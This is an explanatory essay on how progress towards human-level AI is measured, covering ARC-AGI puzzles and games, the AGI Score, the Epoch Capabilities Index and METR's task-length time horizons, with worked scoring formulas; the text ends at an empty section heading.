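The Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues give this result more weight than most because the Olympiad's organisers certified it, whereas developers usually report their own scores.

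AI has since solved problems to which nobody knew the answer, so it can't have memorised the solutions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These results show that AI can do advanced mathematics, but they don't show whether such a model has the other abilities people have.

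Kelly and colleagues tested those other abilities with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a model had to answer four closely related questions correctly in a row, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of this fall comes from the stricter rule, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions right only 89% of the time. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

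### What the time to saturation measures

AI passed the human baseline on GLUE in a little over a year, on SuperGLUE in under two years, on MMLU in just over three and on GPQA in about one. These times depend mostly on how hard the designers made each test, so they are a poor measure of how close AI is to human level.

If AI's ability doubles every year and examiners always write tests that require four times the ability of current models, each test will last two years, whether human-level AI is ten times or a million times more capable than today's. If progress sped up, models would pass tests sooner, but examiners could hide the change by aiming higher, as HLE's creators did. We can therefore learn something about the rate of progress from how long tests last, if we know how ambitious the examiners were, but we can't learn how much distance remains.

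The difficulty of writing the next exam is more informative. Even in 2024, more than four in five attempts to stump the models for HLE failed, although the contributors were mostly academics writing in their own fields. When Artificial Analysis adopted HLE-Diamond in October 2026, the top score was already 68%, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a "legacy" test. Examiners are running out of short, definite-answer questions that experts can answer and AI can't. AI has nearly closed the gap to human experts on this kind of test.

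Other kinds of test may still show a gap. Artificial Analysis now gives HLE-Diamond only a tenth of the weight in its overall index and much more to long tasks, such as changing real software and carrying out scientific analyses. Another approach is to look for problems that ordinary people solve easily and AI doesn't, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

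## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to be easy for people and hard for machines

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge from its designers, a system can reach any standard at a chosen task and still be helpless at an unfamiliar one. Deep Blue, for example, could do nothing except play chess.

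Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose one person takes ten minutes to learn a new card game and another takes a month to play it equally well. The first learned far more efficiently, unless that person already knew a similar game. To compare learners fairly, we have to consider what they knew beforehand, how much they practised and how different the task is from anything they practised.

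By this definition, a test that rewards practice measures the wrong thing. That rules out chess, and also the knowledge exams on which language models already score near the top, since a model may have trained on thousands of similar questions. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to everyone and required only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the difference between inside and outside. In 2019 he published a collection of such tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

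### One puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Here is an invented example. In the first pair, the starting grid has a closed green ring and a green hook on a black background. In the finished grid, the inside of the ring is yellow and the hook hasn't changed. The second pair has two rings of different sizes, and both turn yellow inside. In the third, a ring with a gap stays empty. The new grid has five green shapes, three of them closed, so the solver should colour the insides of those three yellow.

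Most people would see this within seconds. Guessing is hopeless because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours. Memorising the answer doesn't help with the next puzzle, because each has its own rule.

### ARC-AGI-1: slow years, then o3

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human baseline for the first version based on only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. AI scored far lower for years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the record was still around 34% by early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

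Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had increased the training compute for such models more than 10,000-fold in between.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation co-founded by Chollet that now runs the tests, put the cost at about $26 a puzzle in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

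Cost matters because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Prices then fell quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 92% for $1.04 a puzzle. AI was by then cheaper than people and nearly as accurate. Several models have since reached 98.5%.

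Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could tell how much the training had helped.

### ARC-AGI-2: harder rules and the problem of practice

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the coloured grids but used more complicated rules. A solver might have to apply several rules in order, or realise that a shape in one part of the grid stands for an instruction about another part. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people solved. The average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

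Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30%. The version OpenAI released to the public, which differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024, scored 3% in May 2025. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. In 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 72% at $2.74 a puzzle, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

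Practice may explain part of this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Millions of repetitions would cover so many possible rules that few puzzles would be new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it.

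Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and in its reasoning the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Gemini had clearly trained on material about ARC, but the colour code is public, so the model could have learned it without practising on millions of puzzles.

Small specialised systems are a bigger problem for the claim that the puzzles measure general intelligence. ARC Prize reports that a network with about 7 million parameters scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about twelve times o3's percentage on a different set. It would be odd to call that network closer to human-level AI than o3, which could write software and answer questions on dozens of subjects.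 Aguilera Briones objects more generally that Chollet's definition of intelligence, as applied in ARC-AGI, may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

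ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people have finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

The scoring counts moves, because a player who needs fewer moves has learned the game from less experience. For each level:

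level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's moves)²

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 10, an AI that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap stops unusually fast levels from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, the second 2/15 and so on. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many moves on those levels, it scores 10%.

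Squaring makes an inefficient AI look further from human level than a simple count of completed levels would. But scores at launch were low by any standard. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5%, about what an AI would get if it matched people on the first level of one game in every 13 and completed nothing else.

A score of 100% is also well above the human average, because each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it and anyone slower than the baseline loses marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

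*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this scheme lets an AI compute for any length of time between moves without losing marks. The paper attributes scores on the benchmark more to perception than to planning. If that is right, the scores partly reflect the format, since people see a picture where a model usually gets 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize disagrees. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed for ARC games, though it read the same numbers both times. On another game it scored 0% with or without the software, so the software's strategies didn't carry over.

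### The same model with and without its memory

Scores stayed near zero until the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 then scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-5.6's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's researchers found that ARC Prize's test software explained much of GPT-5.6's low score. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record became too long, the software deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

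Chollet accepted the change. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allowed general settings that every customer can use, but not software that contains knowledge about the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for a standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and for one adapted to how each company manages memory.

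| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

AI has closed the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measures when tested on the adapted setup, but the best model is still about 20 points short on the standard one. ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it does allow a fair comparison between companies. But the adapted setup is the better comparison with people, because they don't forget their reasoning after every move. Its settings contain no information about the games, so they can't give the model the rules it is supposed to discover.

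Even GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. That estimate probably refers to the public games. The private games are harder for people too, so the human average on them may well be lower.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Models that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as a person. This differed from ARC Prize's expectation that AI might finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. Whether AI learns these games "as efficiently as a human can", in ARC Prize's words, depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a person cost less than $18 including the bonus for finishing.

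Developers can also still train their models for the test. ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones, so practice helps less than it did with the grid puzzles. But the foundation can't tell whether a developer has trained its model on thousands of games invented in the same style.

### Whether each new version moves the endpoint

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". In ARC Prize's view, AGI has not arrived while people can still make such tasks. The foundation never promised that a high score on any one version of ARC-AGI would prove that AGI had arrived, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

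Critics can fairly object that when AI reaches the endpoint, ARC Prize announces another. The foundation itself calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". Its defence is that the criterion has stayed the same and only the examples have changed. This is logically sound, because one task that people find easy and AI can't learn is enough to show that AI lacks some human ability, while even success on a hundred tasks doesn't rule out another it would fail.

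The criterion is better for rejecting claims of AGI than for measuring the distance to it. It doesn't quantify the remaining gap, and if designers fail to find a new task, they may just have run out of ideas. The standard for "easy" has also loosened. People needed 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and five minutes in the second, and a game in the third could qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

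People who write knowledge exams can always ask about something more obscure, but ARC Prize has to keep its tests within what ordinary people can do. The shrinking time its tests last is therefore informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months on the adapted setup.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. People invent things in everyday life, such as a way to prop open a door with a shoe, so such tasks could still be easy for them. But if the tasks need ideas that most people wouldn't have, an AI could fail ARC-AGI-4 without falling short of ordinary human ability.

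## Scoring AI as a percentage of human ability

The ARC-AGI puzzles and games test a narrow range of abilities, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether an AI system can follow a film or remember last week's conversation. Intelligence tests for people cover a wider range by combining many short tests of different abilities. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MMLU, and 32 co-authors adapted this approach to AI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and measure progress towards it with an AGI Score from 0% to 100%.

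### The AGI Score

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For over a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory uses these groups to arrange abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

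Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
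| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Highlight every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

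(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.)

Evaluators assign the AGI Score by hand rather than with a fixed exam. *A Definition of AGI* describes what a system should be able to do and gives examples, and evaluators judge whether it can, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two evaluators can give the same system different scores. The paper's website shows results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores are more than a year behind the best models.

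### How an average can hide a zero

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100% on one ability and 0% on another gets the same average as one that scores 50% on both. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten ability scores alongside the overall score.

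A geometric mean is much stricter. For ten abilities, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0% by this measure, which hides the progress between them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, so no amount of skill at maths should make up for a missing memory. He uses a family of averages:

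Mₚ = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at p = 0 it is the geometric mean. Fourati averages Mₚ over every value of p from −1 to 1. Using the earlier version of the AGI Score, he gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%.

These results depend heavily on how Fourati treats a score of zero. He replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. If he had used 1% of full marks, which no memory test could distinguish from a millionth, the geometric mean would be 39% and his own measure would rise from 24% to about 36%.

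Fourati's measure also makes progress look very sudden. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only three points higher, but by his formula its score would more than double, to about 55%. That would be reasonable if poor memory holds the other abilities back. But this is an assumption built into the formula, and the score would rise just as much if any other ability rose from zero.

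As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability. Models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Whether 43% of the distance remains

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say the AGI Score suggests that AI is already halfway to AGI. Khoja, who also co-wrote the paper on the score, gives a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The score rose by 30 percentage points in the 2.4 years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, it would reach 95% in the second half of 2028, which is close to Khoja's median forecast.

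The results for individual abilities make the extrapolation look less reliable. Long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on any of them. Ten of the 30 points gained came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked altogether and which developers can add only once.

The points are also unlikely to be equally hard to earn. GPT-5 got four points for transcribing speech. Models might gain all ten points for long-term memory storage at once if developers find a good way for them to keep learning after training, or it might take decades. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. If memory storage counted for a quarter of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 48%.

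It is unclear how a real person would score. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing measures of progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. If a typical graduate would score 85%, GPT-5's score of 57% would be 28 points below a typical graduate's, although it is 43 points below 100%.

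Whether GPT-5 deserves a zero for memory storage depends on what counts as part of the AI system. Developers can compensate for poor memory by having the model reread a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and expect it to fail on tasks that involve weeks of accumulated information. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that kept good notes could do well. Such workarounds can help, since better handling of old material nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

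Tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. A person who can hold a list of words in mind and rearrange it probably has a good working memory in general, because these skills are usually correlated in people. But GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, only one point out of four with images, and none out of two with sound. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for profiling AI abilities, similarly suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

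The AGI Score also leaves out movement, touch and specialised professional skills. An AI system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to cook a meal or do an accountant's job.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

If one underlying ability drives all the others, improvements in maths are a sign that the weaker abilities will improve too, and a single percentage is a fair summary. If the abilities are separate, developers have to close each gap individually.

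People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. A single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to language models. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding, one factor accounts for 90% of the variation.

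That doesn't mean AI has a more general intelligence than people do. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so their scores would correlate across benchmarks even if developers had improved each ability separately. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are higher when the data include models released years apart.

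Krakauer reduces this problem by comparing models from the same period on four benchmarks. The general factor explains 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next few months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised. But an analysis of four models can find at most three factors, and Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm the change statistically.

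Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a wider range of benchmarks and finds that the main factor explains about half the variation in scores. A much weaker second factor separates models that are good at using computers and completing long tasks from those that are better at vision and advanced maths. The five models that score highest on this second factor are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". Epoch takes this as slight evidence that abilities are separate, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at maths.

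None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests whether a model can store new memories. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, but both models scored zero for memory storage. Whatever general ability these models have doesn't seem to improve every skill.

### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) sorts AI systems into levels instead of scoring them as a percentage of the way to AGI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The framework rates narrow and general systems separately, so Deep Blue is a Virtuoso at chess but has no general rating. As Aguilera Briones recounts, the paper places leading language models at Emerging and treats Competent as the level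 closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

The ladder ranks systems but doesn't show how far apart the levels are. An AI system could improve for years and remain Emerging because of a few weak abilities, then become Competent after one small improvement. The percentiles don't show the distance either, because they describe differences between people, which have no fixed relation to how hard it is to move an AI system from one level to the next.

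Two proposals from 2026 would replace the single level with a profile. Burnell and colleagues would use private tests to find the percentage of people that an AI system beats on each of the ten abilities they list. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. In March 2026 they launched a public contest to create such tests.

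Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure performance in human standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary, and about two thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average.) On the AIME maths competition, the human average was 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2:

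(13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2 standard deviations above average

On ARC-AGI-1 the model was about 1 standard deviation below the human average of 64.2%. The spread between a model's results gives its "jaggedness index", which is 0 if the model's score relative to people is the same on every test. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index of 1.50 on these two tests. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has an index of 0.91, mainly because it is much better at the puzzles.

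This method gives the scale a human reference point, but the people who take AIME are far better at maths than the average adult, so zero means something different on each test. Both tests also have maximum scores, so a model with perfect marks would be 2.5 standard deviations above average in maths and 1.6 in the puzzles. Its index would be about 0.5, which would make it seem uneven even though it had made no mistakes. Morris and colleagues also caution that without more research, it is hard to know whether an AI system that scores highly on cognitive tests will do well at practical work.

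### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI sets people aside and compares AI models with each other. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. It adapts a technique from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

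expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI and the coding benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model's ability has to rise by about 13 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and by about 35 points on WeirdML.

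Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first and model B scores 80%, which puts B about 14 points above A. B then scores 50% on the second and model C scores 80%, which puts C about 14 points above B. C is therefore about 28 points above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. This lets Epoch keep extending the scale as old benchmarks become saturated, as long as some models have informative scores on both old and new ones.

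Epoch's scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a 10-point gain multiplies the expected ratio of right to wrong answers by about eight, whatever the model's starting score.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 is highest with 162.5. No model released in the following two months beat it, but it was still within the range expected from the trend. (GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included.)

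An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found that progress nearly doubled in speed, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The apparent size of the acceleration depends partly on the scale. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete, which began to grow only 40% faster over much the same period.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, so training towards particular tests can inflate it. A specialised model may also score low despite excelling in its own field.

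The ECI measures a rate of progress, but it can't give a date for human-level AI because it has no human endpoint. Adding one is difficult because different tasks are hard for people and for models. Someone who gets the average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 would have an ECI of about 148 by Epoch's formula, just below GPT-5. But online workers without special knowledge did worse than GPT-3 on MMLU, which would put them far below GPT-4's 126. The two placements are therefore more than 22 points apart, which at 14 points a year would change the date by more than a year and a half. By either placement, AI had passed the average person by August 2025, even though GPT-5 still couldn't remember a person from a conversation the day before.

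## Task length: how METR's time horizon is calculated

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how quickly AI is improving, but its points mean nothing outside the index. METR measures progress in a more familiar unit, the time that tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed on half its attempts. METR estimates that the horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later.

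### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The first version of METR's test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They vary enormously in length:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
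| Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip | 8 hours |

Ninety-seven of the tasks come from a collection called HCAST and take from a minute to about 30 hours. Seven more are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering. METR wrote the remaining 66, which take at most 30 seconds, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail at every task longer than a minute and couldn't have been measured with the others.

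Software scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. When the result is a matter of degree, such as how fast a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They had the same instructions and tools as the AI, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, estimates in a 2026 note for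 METR that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

METR calculated human completion times for HCAST tasks from only 286 of about 460 attempts. It excluded the rest because people had failed or had some other problem, such as using forbidden AI tools. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

These times are for capable newcomers. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it.

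### Fitting the curve

METR tests each model as an agent, using software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task over many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task and recorded how often it succeeded. Some tasks are similar, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each of them less weight. A family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

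METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty, whereas Epoch estimates difficulty from models' scores. METR therefore only has to fit h and β to each model's results.

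The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling in length reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours.

The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explains about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed at it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

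Solving the formula for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.6

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the slope:

70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 ÷ ln(719 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.60

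We can now predict how often the model will succeed at a task that takes a person 4 hours, or 240 minutes:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (240 ÷ 719)^0.60) ≈ 66%

The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 91% on a 15-minute task and 40% on a 24-hour one. Because success falls slowly with task length, its 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon.

At 99% reliability, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. This figure isn't trustworthy, because METR has far too few tasks to measure reliability that high. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

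### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks would take a person, not how long the model can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Running for longer doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

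A 50% success rate can also give the wrong impression of how agents fail, because an agent that fails at a task will often fail again if it is rerun. GPT-5, whose time horizon was then a little over 2 hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability predicted by METR's type of curve, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

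METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge that builds up over months, so a horizon of 8 or 12 hours doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in every job. Horizons also vary between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Even within software, some work is only worth handing over if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

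The scale has no natural endpoint for human-level AI. An AI system that could complete every task experts can, however long, with at least a 50% chance of success would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone. They reasoned that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn the background a job requires as a new employee does.

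### The trend and the 2026 revision

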